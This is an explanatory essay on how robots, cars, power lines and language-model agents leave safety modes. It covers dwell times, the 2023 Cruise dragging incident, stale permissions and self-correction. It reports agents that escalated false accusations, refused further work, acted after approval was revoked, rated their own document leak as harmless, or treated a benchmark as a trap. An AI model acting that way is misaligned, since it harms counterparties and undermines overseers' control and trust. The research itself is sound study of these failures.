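For example, if every switch doubles the deviation and either controller halves it in three seconds, the robot has to wait more than three seconds between switches. Switching every two seconds increases the deviation by about 26% each time, while switching every four seconds reduces it by about 21%. The formula assumes that both controllers reduce the deviation, which nobody has shown for an unproven main controller. In a Simplex system, the dwell time can therefore ensure only that the main controller starts from a settled state.

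*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* describes a delivery robot with a dwell time. Control returns when

*t* ≥ *t*₀ + *T* and the network's next command would keep the robot in the safe region,

where *t*₀ is the time of the takeover. To find *T*, the researchers simulated the fallback controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, nearly 1.2 million runs in all. In the slowest run that started in the safe region, the robot took 12.45 seconds to settle on its path, so they set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds.

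The robot has to wait this long after every takeover, even if it settles in two seconds. At the fallback controller's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, it covers about six metres in that time, which is most of one side of the square test track. The paper cites the long dwell time as one reason for the robot's lower average speed.

Based on the simulations, the robot should have strayed at most 0.681 metres from its path under the fallback controller. It strayed 0.936 metres on the square track because the simulated random paths had not included such sharp corners. This was still within the one-metre limit, but the dwell time came from the same simulations and may also be too short for sharp corners.

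In a later design, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replace the clock with a test of the robot's state. Let *x* hold the robot's sideways distance from the path and its error in direction. The system computes

*V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*,

where *P* is a fixed matrix that determines how much each error counts. *V* is zero when the robot is exactly on its path, and grows as the robot strays or turns away. Control returns when

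*V*(*x*) ≤ *α* × *c*.

The states with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* form an ellipse. Jäger and colleagues verified in advance that the fallback controller is contracting inside this ellipse, meaning that paths from slightly different starting points draw closer together, so the effects of a disturbance die away. Because the factor *α* is below 1, the robot has to be well inside the ellipse before control returns, which provides the hysteresis.

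A robot that settles quickly can therefore return to normal control quickly. In simulations that used the same simplified equations as the design, the fallback controller ran for 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average and never for more than 4.45 seconds. In a more realistic simulator, one of the two fallback controllers took an average of 5.9 seconds to recover on a winding path. The robots and tests differ too much to compare these times directly with 12.45 seconds, but testing the state should generally waste less time than using a timer set for the worst case.

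Jäger and colleagues argue that no dwell time is needed once the robot is inside the ellipse, because the system is then stable however often it switches. They seem to claim more than they verified, since their analysis covers the fallback controllers and the main controller could still drive the robot out of the ellipse. Once control is handed back, safety again depends on the entry test. The hysteresis may also matter less than expected here. They tried *α* values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the more realistic simulator and found no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to its path.

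A robot can switch repeatedly between controllers and still complete its task. Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, study behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's controllers in a hierarchy. They present a theorem that can be used to show that a robot reaches its goal even when its controllers take over from one another in cycles.

### Planning the return

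The conditions so far ask whether a return is safe or stable, and ignore whether it is worthwhile. A car might pass any of them just before it enters a foggy stretch of road where it would need the fallback controller again. Luo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Simplex, uses a tree search for the return to take such things into account. It gives each choice of controller a reward,

*R* = *α*₁ × speed − *α*₂ × collision likelihood − *α*₃ × switching penalty,

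and chooses the one with the highest expected total over the next three sections of road, counting later rewards slightly less. The switching penalty grows with the number of switches so far. Luo and colleagues set the weights to 1, 1 and 0.5. With 500 simulated futures for each decision, the search took 0.94 seconds on average, which would be too slow for an emergency stop but is acceptable while the fallback controller is driving.

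A fixed rule also forbids a return at intersections, at roundabouts and during lane changes, whatever the search recommends. The two controllers drive at different speeds, so switching between them can unsettle the car, and these are bad places for that to happen. In the tests, removing the rule had only a minor effect on three of the four tracks.

Luo and colleagues ran each system 30 times on each of four simulated tracks. One competitor also switched both ways, but chose the controller with the better immediate reward. Combining the results for all four tracks gives the following totals and averages:

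| Camera | Unfinished runs out of 120, short-sighted | Unfinished runs out of 120, tree search | Returns per run, short-sighted | Returns per run, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Intermittent fault | 21 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Permanent fault | 33 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The tree search left fewer runs unfinished than the short-sighted system in all three conditions. It returned control less often with a working camera but slightly more often with an intermittent fault, so its advantage with the intermittent fault probably came from choosing better moments to return control. With a working camera, its median travel time was shorter on two tracks and longer on the other two.

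The tests also show that staying on a fallback controller is not always safe. On the suburban track, the fallback controller finished none of its 30 runs when it drove alone. A system that could switch to it but never back also failed all 30, while both systems that could switch in either direction finished every run with a working camera.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the search learned its models of weather, traffic and faults from the same kind of simulation that Luo and colleagues used to test it. They also acknowledge that nobody can formally verify the method. Given enough time, the search finds the best choice according to its model, but the model may be wrong.

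### How the weights can bias the decision

Even with a perfect model, the weights can make the system leave its safety mode too early or never. If *α*₁ and *α*₂ are both 1, and speed and collision likelihood are both scaled from 0 to 1, a speed gain of 0.3 offsets a 30-percentage-point rise in collision likelihood, which few passengers would accept. The system performed well in the tests, perhaps because the difference in risk between the two controllers was usually either very small or very large.

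Raising *α*₂ to 1,000 causes the opposite problem. The same gain in speed then makes up for a rise in collision likelihood of only 0.03 percentage points. If the estimates of that likelihood are wrong by a whole point, the errors determine whether the car hands back control. And if the main controller always looks slightly riskier because it drives faster, the car will never return to it.

A short planning horizon can also keep a car in its safety mode. Suppose leaving that mode carries a penalty of 0.5 and then gains 0.1 for every section of road. Over the three sections that the search considers, the gain is only 0.3, so the car stays in its safety mode. Repeating this calculation at each decision could keep it there for 20 sections, although leaving at the start would have gained 2.0, well above the 0.5 penalty.

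Luo and colleagues observed such effects when they varied the weights. The car scored best on speed with full weight on speed and no switching penalty, but it also had collisions or failed runs. It became much slower with no weight on speed and the full switching penalty.

The bias is harder to spot in a policy trained in advance on such a reward, because the trade-off between speed and risk is spread across a neural network's weights instead of written in a formula. Training can also add its own bias. If handing control back too hastily seldom leads to a crash in the training runs, the policy may learn to treat it as harmless.

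One remedy is to remove safety from the sum and set a maximum collision likelihood for every return. The designer then uses the reward only to choose among returns within that limit, so no gain in speed can justify exceeding it. The system must still estimate the likelihood accurately, and a limit set too low will again keep the car in its safety mode.

### Does the return condition affect safety?

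Phan and colleagues claim that the return condition does not affect safety. This claim relies on the entry test catching any later mistake in time. SOTER's proof works in much the same way.

The argument is mathematically correct, but it depends on accurate sensors and an accurate model. Phan and colleagues note that a system that cannot observe its full state can usually reconstruct it from earlier readings, but that the reconstruction is prone to error.

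If takeovers can fail, the return condition affects safety because it determines how often takeovers are needed. Suppose one takeover in 1,000 fails. A machine whose loose return condition leads to ten takeovers a day has a 97% chance of at least one failed takeover in a year. If a stricter condition reduces this to one takeover a month, the chance is about 1%.

Jäger and colleagues' experiments show how badly takeovers can go when the model is wrong. They reversed the main controller's steering, so that the fallback controller had to step in, and set a limit of one metre from the path. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the design, it was enough for the entry test to look one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. The same test failed on a real robot, whose motion the equations described less accurately. Adding up the results for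 three circular tracks and three choices of fallback controller gives:

| How far the entry test looked ahead | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead compensated for this by starting each takeover earlier. However, Jäger and colleagues found the right distance by trial and error, and no proof supports it. Even 70 takeovers without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

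Requiring more clearance before handing back control does not fix a faulty entry test. Suppose a wet floor halves the rover's braking power, so that it needs 0.40 metres to stop from full speed instead of 0.20. The network still regains control at 0.81 metres, and the entry test still lets the rover drive to 0.41 metres from the obstacle. The rover then stops one centimetre away instead of 21, and a slightly wetter floor would cause a crash. Requiring two metres of clearance for the return would make this situation rarer, but the rover would still brake too late whenever it occurred.

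The system can look for such errors while the fallback controller is driving by comparing the predicted result of each command with what the machine actually does. If the rover takes twice the predicted distance to stop, it should recalculate both thresholds using the deceleration it has just measured before returning control, however much clearance it has. At a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the fallback controller would have to take over from the network at 0.61 metres and return control at 1.01 metres.

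## Carrying out the return: trial steps, retry limits and leftover permissions

A machine that has met its return condition still has to get from its safety mode back to normal behaviour, and it can go wrong on the way. Suppose that while the warehouse cart waits in aisle 6, the fleet server lets other carts use a staff walkway that is normally closed to them. One emergency declaration now supports a restrictive mode for the first cart and a permissive override for the others. When someone takes the object away, a sound return has six steps:

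| Step | In the warehouse | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new emergency actions | The server sends no more carts into the walkway | A cart enters while the server is withdrawing the permission |
| 2. Confirm the current state | The first cart takes fresh readings, and the server locates every other cart | Nobody notices a cart that is already in the walkway |
| 3. Withdraw permissions | The server cancels the walkway routes and checks that each cart has dropped them | A cart follows a stored route an hour later |
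| 4. Restore functions in stages | The first cart drives slowly, then at full speed, then with a load | A remaining fault appears at full speed under a heavy load |
| 5. Watch for relapse | The cart keeps stricter limits for a few minutes | The same fault returns and the cart treats it as a new one |
| 6. Close the record | The server stores the evidence and lists anything unfinished | A cart stays stranded in the walkway overnight |

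The freeze applies only to actions under the old declaration, so the cart still stops if a person steps in front of it during step 4. Permissions are removed before functions are restored because the two can be dangerous together. If the server restored normal speeds first, carts that still had permission to use the walkway could drive through it at full speed.

Restoring functions in stages is also useful because the main controller may perform badly in the situation it inherits. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) studied a simulated car that often got stuck under a driving policy learned by trial and error. Adding a simple program that reversed the car out of trouble lowered the policy's score in all three driving scenarios, which they attribute to interventions that the policy had never met in training. A policy trained to account for the interventions scored better. They ran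 only 20 episodes per condition, and the score measures driving performance more than safety. Even so, the result is a reason to test the main controller from the states in which a recovery actually leaves the machine.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath. She survived with injuries, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

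Cruise (2024) filed an investigation of the accident with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its scattered timelines and drew the safety lessons that the investigators had left out of their scope. The table gives times relative to the moment the taxi hit her:

| Time | Event | What the taxi's software had |
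|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Correct tracks of both, and no prediction that either would enter the taxi's lane |
| About −2 s | The Nissan carries her forward | Only intermittent tracking of her from here on |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane | The last chance to avoid her by braking |
| −0.25 s | The taxi begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph | An unidentified object in the space ahead |
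| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision, wrongly placed at the side of the car |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | An anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops | A map error that ruled out this stopping place |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over | No track of the pedestrian |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the movement | A traction control event |
| 5.8 s | The taxi begins its final stop | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation |
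| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | Still no track of the pedestrian |

After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop and stay put or stop in the outermost lane, out of traffic. It chose based partly on what the taxi had hit and where on the car the impact was. The software failed to identify the object, but this did no damage here because it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. However, it got the location of the impact wrong, because the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and chose the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it set off to find somewhere else to stop.

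Pulling over was itself a safety response, so the taxi never went back to normal driving. But pulling over wrongly replaced an emergency stop and let the taxi move again, which the stop would have prevented. A designer who guards only the return to normal driving would miss this change. Any switch between safety modes that restores an ability needs the same fresh evidence as a full return.

The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off based on the judgement it had made at impact. Koopman proposes that before a vehicle moves, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. This check would have kept the taxi where it was, because the software had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, the taxi had just hit something the software treated as possibly a person, and the pedestrian's position was now missing. As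 with the cart's broken lidar, losing track of someone is not evidence that she has gone. The check relies on neither the impact location nor the map, so it would have worked even though both were wrong.

A car with no sensors underneath will often be unable to pass such a check alone. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over, so a very short wait would have let them approve or refuse the move. They would have been an imperfect safeguard, since remote staff classed the accident as a minor collision even though one operator, in notes from a later interview, describes seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing bumps. The car also had better evidence than it used, since its left wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs from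 the impact to the final stop.

Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its taxis to move again so quickly partly because the public had criticized them for stopping and blocking streets. If he is right, an effort to keep taxis from staying stopped too long made them more likely to leave their safety mode too early.

A separate monitor, which compared the rotation of the four wheels, ended the dragging. It detected a fault in the car rather than a trapped person, but stopping was the right response to both. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. This is a good argument for watching for relapse with a signal that played no part in the decision to move. However, the monitor was slow, reacting four seconds after the taxi moved off, and the taxi took three more seconds to stop.

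Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 units of its driverless software, describes a collision detection subsystem that could make the car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise estimated that this fault could again lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the fault.

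The recall replaced the subsystem's software, and Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they ran again. The filing does not explain how the new software decides whether to move, and does not mention the map error. If the update only classifies this kind of impact correctly, the software could misclassify the next unusual collision in a different way, with the same result. A rule against moving until everyone is accounted for would also protect against unforeseen mistakes.

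The accident also shows why the record should stay open until the return is over. Within minutes, the taxi sent its remote staff a 14-second video that ended before the pullover. According to the investigation for Cruise, staff drafted a statement for reporters shortly after midnight, saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The first company-wide message saying that the car had moved again, with the pedestrian underneath, went out at 3:45 a.m.

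### Trial returns in power lines and software

Where a mistake would do little damage, a system can test whether an emergency is over by restoring some of its normal behaviour and watching the result. Power companies have long done this with reclosers, which are automatic switches on overhead lines. Most faults on these lines are temporary, such as those caused by lightning or a branch brushing the wire. The recloser opens when it detects a fault current, waits a short time and closes again. It stays closed if the current is normal and reopens if the fault is still there. After a set number of failures, often three or four, it goes into lockout and stays open until someone resets it.

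The trial is useful because a dead line carries no current, so the recloser cannot detect whether the fault remains until it closes again.

Programmers borrowed the idea for services that depend on one another. The software circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*, sits between a program and a service that it calls, such as a shop's website and the company that processes its card payments. It has three states, named after an electrical circuit, in which "closed" means that current can flow:

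| State | What happens to requests | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go through | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses them at once | After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few go through as a trial | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again |

The basic version has no lockout and can keep trying for days, because a failed trial usually means only that one more customer sees an error message. A recloser, however, has to limit its attempts, because closing onto a fault sends a heavy current through a damaged line.

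A successful trial shows only that the system can do what was tested. Suppose the payment company can handle 500 requests a second and 2,000 customers are waiting. If one trial request succeeds and the breaker closes, all 2,000 requests arrive together and the service fails again. Letting through 400 a second instead would clear the queue in five seconds. Power engineers face a similar problem after a long outage, when every heater and refrigerator on the line starts at once. Similarly, a cart that crosses a mopped floor at walking pace may still be unable to brake there from full speed.

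### What a third attempt adds

The right number of attempts depends on how likely the next one is to succeed and how much harm a failure could do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of faults on a line are temporary and the other 20% are permanent and need a repair. A temporary fault has a 70% chance of clearing before the first attempt and, if it is still present, the same chance of clearing before each later one. Each failed attempt has a 1% chance of starting a fire.

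The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. Each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. After two failures, the probability that it is temporary falls from 80% to about 26%, and the third attempt has a 19% chance of success.

| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier ones failed | Out of 1,000 faults, number it clears | Out of 1,000 faults, fires it starts | Worthwhile if a fire is less than this many times as bad as an outage |
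|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 560 | 4.4 | 127 |
| Second | 38% | 168 | 2.7 | 62 |
| Third | 19% | 50 | 2.2 | 23 |
| Fourth | 7% | 15 | 2.1 | 7 |

The third attempt starts half as many fires as the first but restores power less than a tenth as often. The last column shows the number of faults cleared per fire started. If a fire is 50 times as bad as an "outage", which here means leaving the line off until a repair crew arrives, the recloser should lock out after two failed attempts.

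Waiting longer before the third attempt helps only a little, because the attempt cannot succeed more than 26% of the time. The other 74% of faults at that stage are permanent. Sending a crew to inspect the line is more useful. If they find a branch on the wire and remove it, the next attempt is based on new evidence, and the recloser can reasonably restart its count of attempts.

The retry count should not reset too easily. Reclosers usually reset it after the line has gone a set time without a fault. If that time is 30 seconds and a branch swings against the wire every 40 seconds, each contact counts as the first failure of a new fault, and the recloser never locks out. The original MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX also had no effective limit on repeated activations.

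A lockout reduces premature exits but makes the system more likely to stay in safety mode longer than necessary. It works well if someone can come and reset the system. For a machine that nobody can reach, such as a distant spacecraft, the designer may have to allow further attempts at long intervals.

### When a trial is too dangerous

In the example, a fire that was 50 times as bad as an outage justified two attempts. If dry, windy weather raises the chance of a fire from 1% to 10% per failed attempt, the limit for the first attempt falls from 127 to about 13. That is below 50, so even one attempt is too many. Power companies in areas prone to wildfires often switch off automatic reclosing in such weather. They also switch it off while crews are working on a line. They generally don't use it on underground cables, because a damaged cable rarely recovers by itself and a trial would almost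 certainly fail.

A trial is also unsuitable if its smallest step causes the harm. The Cruise taxi could not have tested whether it was safe to move by moving one foot, because even that movement would have hurt the pedestrian. Its monitor also needed four seconds of movement to detect a problem, so the test would have given no useful warning. The artificial pancreas has a milder form of this problem because a trial dose must be small enough for the patient to tolerate even if glucose is still falling.

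In these situations, the system needs evidence it can get without restoring the dangerous function. The taxi could have waited for its remote staff, and a power company can send a crew to inspect the line. If the doubt is about the main controller, shadow running is another option.

### Permissions that outlast the emergency

An emergency permission spreads as other systems rely on it, so cancelling the original can leave copies in force. In the warehouse, a cart may have stored its approved walkway route and may follow it later without requesting permission again. The server may have delegated some deliveries to a contractor's system, which gave the walkway permission to its own carts. A cart may also be halfway along the walkway when the permission is cancelled.

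The server could send a cancellation to everyone concerned, but this works only if its list of recipients is complete and every message arrives in time. A cart that checked its permission at the last junction could enter the walkway a second before the cancellation arrives. A gate at the entrance would be more reliable if it opened only when the server confirmed at that moment that the permission was still valid. The server would then not need to find every copy of the permission, because an outdated copy would not open the gate.

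Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the software equivalent of this gate in *The Detour Is the Danger*. They studied language-model agents that look for another way to finish a task when a tool fails. They built a program that checks a recovery plan before it starts and rechecks the plan's conditions before each sensitive operation. One version fixed the agent's authority to act at the start of the session. The other also checked with the host system, at each operation, whether that authority still held.

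The comparison covered file changes, uploads, database queries and payments. In each area, the researchers changed the authority in seven ways after the plan had passed, for example by revoking it, letting it expire, narrowing its scope or taking the authorisation service offline. This produced 112 final operations that relied on outdated authority. The version with fixed authority rejected none, while the version with live checks rejected all 112. With live checks, legitimate recovery still succeeded in all 16 cases where the authority was still valid, and in all 16 where the agent first had to replace out-of-date evidence.

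The first version scored zero because it had no way to detect a change in authority, though it did catch forged evidence, reused plans and changes to the files or payments. The result shows that these protections do not make up for a missing authority check, but not how often outdated authority causes harm in practice. The tests were also scripted and local, with no language model choosing the steps and the payments going to a small database on the researchers' own system.

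There is some evidence that deployed products have this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. A live check therefore has to confirm both that the permission is still in force and that it covers this exact action.

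It also has to take all its answers from one permission. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner approves a change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A program that looks separately for a live approval and a current version will find the approval for version 7 and the current version 8, although no live approval covers version 8. A car could make the same mistake if it held an unexpired permission to cross the line for an object that has gone, and combined it with a fresh sighting of another object that justifies only braking.

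In Santos-Grueiro's design, the service that carries out the action checks the permission in the same indivisible step, so nothing can change between the check and the action. If another service issues the permissions, it can reserve one for a single use, with a short expiry. Shared software for selecting the permission added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. In one set of coding tasks, three language models submitted 12 changes to a live system after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only whether the files had changed applied all 12, while the protected service applied none. In 11 of 12 such cases, the models then published to a test system for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed.

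Neither design helps with actions that bypass the check or with conditions that nobody wrote into the policy. Both also block any action whose permission they cannot confirm. That is the right default for entering the walkway, but a cart already inside would be stuck if leaving required the same confirmation. Permission to enter should include permission to leave, lasting until the cart is out.

### Undoing, compensating and stopping

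Revoking a permission prevents further use of it but does not undo actions already taken with it. The guarantee in Santos-Grueiro's paper explicitly excludes recovery and information already disclosed. What a system can do about an earlier action depends on the kind of effect that action had.

Undoing puts things back as they were. If the server opens the walkway in its route table and deletes the entry before any cart reads it, nothing remains of the change. Compensating adds a new action that offsets the old one. A refund makes up for a mistaken payment, but the customer has been without the money for some days and the bank may keep its fee. Stopping prevents further harm but leaves the existing harm in place. An agent that has emailed half a customer list to the wrong address can stop sending the rest, but the recipient already has the first half.

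Confusing a return to an earlier position with undoing harm can lead to further harm. When the Cruise taxi came to its final stop, according to Koopman, a tyre was resting on the pedestrian's leg. Emergency workers asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they had freed her. Driving back along the same path would have returned the car to its earlier position, but would not have undone the injury and might have made it worse.

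Designers should work out the steps that will offset an emergency action before the system takes it. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed this for long database operations. Each step has a compensating step that offsets it, and if a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for those already completed. The compensating steps need permission too. If revocation removes all of an agent's power over payments, the agent can no longer refund the payments it made during the emergency. It should keep permission to refund those payments and nothing else.

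Abandoning an action halfway can be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting it. If the F-16's ground-avoidance software levelled the wings and then handed control back to a pilot who was still unconscious, the aircraft would go on diving. A car that stopped when its permission to cross the centre line expired could be left standing in the oncoming lane.

Revocation should therefore take effect at the next point where the machine can safely stop or turn back. Suppose a cart is four metres into a 12-metre staff walkway, moving at one metre per second. It could reverse out in four seconds or finish crossing in eight, and either is probably better than stopping among the staff. If someone is standing behind it, finishing is better.

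This allowance could extend an emergency permission indefinitely, since a cart could always report that it is still finishing something. The permission to finish should therefore specify where the action ends, set a time limit, and rule out new deliveries on the way. If the cart has not left the walkway within, say, 15 seconds, something else has gone wrong, and the server should treat it as a new emergency.

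## When the system doing the re-checking is a language model

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Each model worked as an agent: a program repeatedly prompted it for an action, carried out the action and returned the result. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and directed a helper program to fill the machine. These tasks are simple, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, often because it mistook an ordinary event for a crisis.

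The usual trigger was a delivery that came later in the day than the agent assumed. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected date, and agents tried to restock that morning as if the goods were already in storage, so the attempt failed. They only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery, or check the inventory again later.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, concluded that a supplier had charged it and sent nothing. The goods had arrived after Haiku checked its inventory, and a second check would have shown them, but Haiku never made one. It emailed the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. The fees were a normal running cost, but Haiku counted them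 as damage done by the supplier.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer on average, had a similar run. It could not stock its machine because it thought an order had already arrived. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, so it declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It still had $476 of its $500, but it refused repeated prompts to continue, in effect locking itself into a restrictive mode.

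### When the alarm, the reasons and the check are all text

The warehouse cart gets its alarm from a lidar, and a separate program can test the reasons for it. In a language-model agent, a single model may write the alarm, the reasons for it and the later verdict on whether it still holds. The model also rereads its own earlier text at each re-check, because that text is part of its context, the material it works from to produce its next step. A re-check is therefore not neutral if the context already contains 40 emails accusing a supplier of theft.

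The original evidence can also drop out of the context while the conclusion stays in. Agents in Vending-Bench saw only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their history, and Haiku's runs reached that limit after 32 days on average. By day 77, the one inventory check had probably dropped out, but the daily emails kept repeating the accusation. Each email looked like further support for the claim, but all of them came from a single observation made too early. Doyle's truth maintenance system was built to exclude this kind of circular support.

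In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, broke the circle without any new information. The agent had announced that its business had failed and had done nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old delivery email and noticed that the email's date was later than the agent's failed attempt to restock. It told the helper program to try again and made some sales.

More memory did not prevent these failures. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. They also found that one small model did worse when given more memory.

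### How current models do

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes real problems. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. An agent therefore has to tell real alarms from false ones and cannot do well by ignoring them all.

Newer models do much better. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average balance of $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. The best average in the first version was $2,218, although the two versions differ in length and scoring. Andon Labs also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders, which may explain part of the gain. Both leading models still fall well short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make, a figure cited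 in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

A bank balance is only indirect evidence about false alarms, because a model can lose money in other ways. The leading models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, which is more direct evidence. An agent that had spent months threatening a supplier or refusing to work would not use its tools so steadily.

新智元, however, reports a different kind of misreading. Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th with $9,628, recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and paid 40% more than others for the same goods, though Andon Labs attributes only part of its low score to caution. The model was right that it was in a test, but a bankrupt supplier still needs replacing in a test. A model that suspects its evidence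 is staged can dismiss a real alarm or invent a false one.

### Can a model correct itself by thinking again?

Early research suggested that a language model could not correct its own reasoning just by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to solve problems, review their answers and then answer again. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, which an agent re-checking an emergency would not have, the older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

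These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to check their reasoning. They also don't show why the reviews failed. A model may not know enough to find its error, or it may miss an error it could have found.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appeared in the user's message, and in the other it appeared in the model's own unfinished answer. If a model corrects the first but not the second, it has the necessary knowledge. Tsui measures the difference as

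blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

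Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which typically contained no words like "Wait". Examples written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, typically contained 30 to 170 of them.

The experiment has two limitations as evidence about emergencies. Every problem contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as GPT-4 did in the earlier study. The errors were also planted, whereas Tsui separately tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors when they were presented as someone else's text, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the others.

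### Leniency towards one's own actions

An agent that re-checks an emergency usually has to judge its own actions as well as its answer. It may have stopped a service, threatened a supplier or allowed itself something normally forbidden. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models judge computer code and the use of tools such as email. They changed only how they presented the code or action, which appeared in a new conversation, in a user's message, or as something the model had just done.

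On a coding task, a model in a new conversation rated working code above broken code in about 99 of 100 randomly chosen pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). When the model rated code it had just written, this fell to about 92 pairs if the rating came in a later turn (0.92) and 89 if it came in the same turn (0.89). Compared with ratings in a new conversation, these ratings rose most for code that did not work.

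Some individual changes were much larger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

The cause seems to be the structure of the conversation. Placing the action among the model's own earlier turns had a large effect, while telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A developer who tests a checker on stored examples written by others may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own behaviour.

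In an emergency, this leniency can make either error more likely. A model that has declared an emergency may be too ready to approve what it did under the declaration, which leads to overstay. Once it has declared the emergency over, it may be just as ready to approve the return to normal operation.

### Commitment to an earlier decision

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, a habit known as escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated a classic experiment on this with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model chose one of two company divisions to receive $10 million, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

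When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million on average, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice. People do the reverse, escalating most when they were responsible for the first choice. The model's result seems to conflict with Malberg and colleagues (2024), who, according to *CogBias* (2026), found that models recommend continuing failing projects when told about money already spent.

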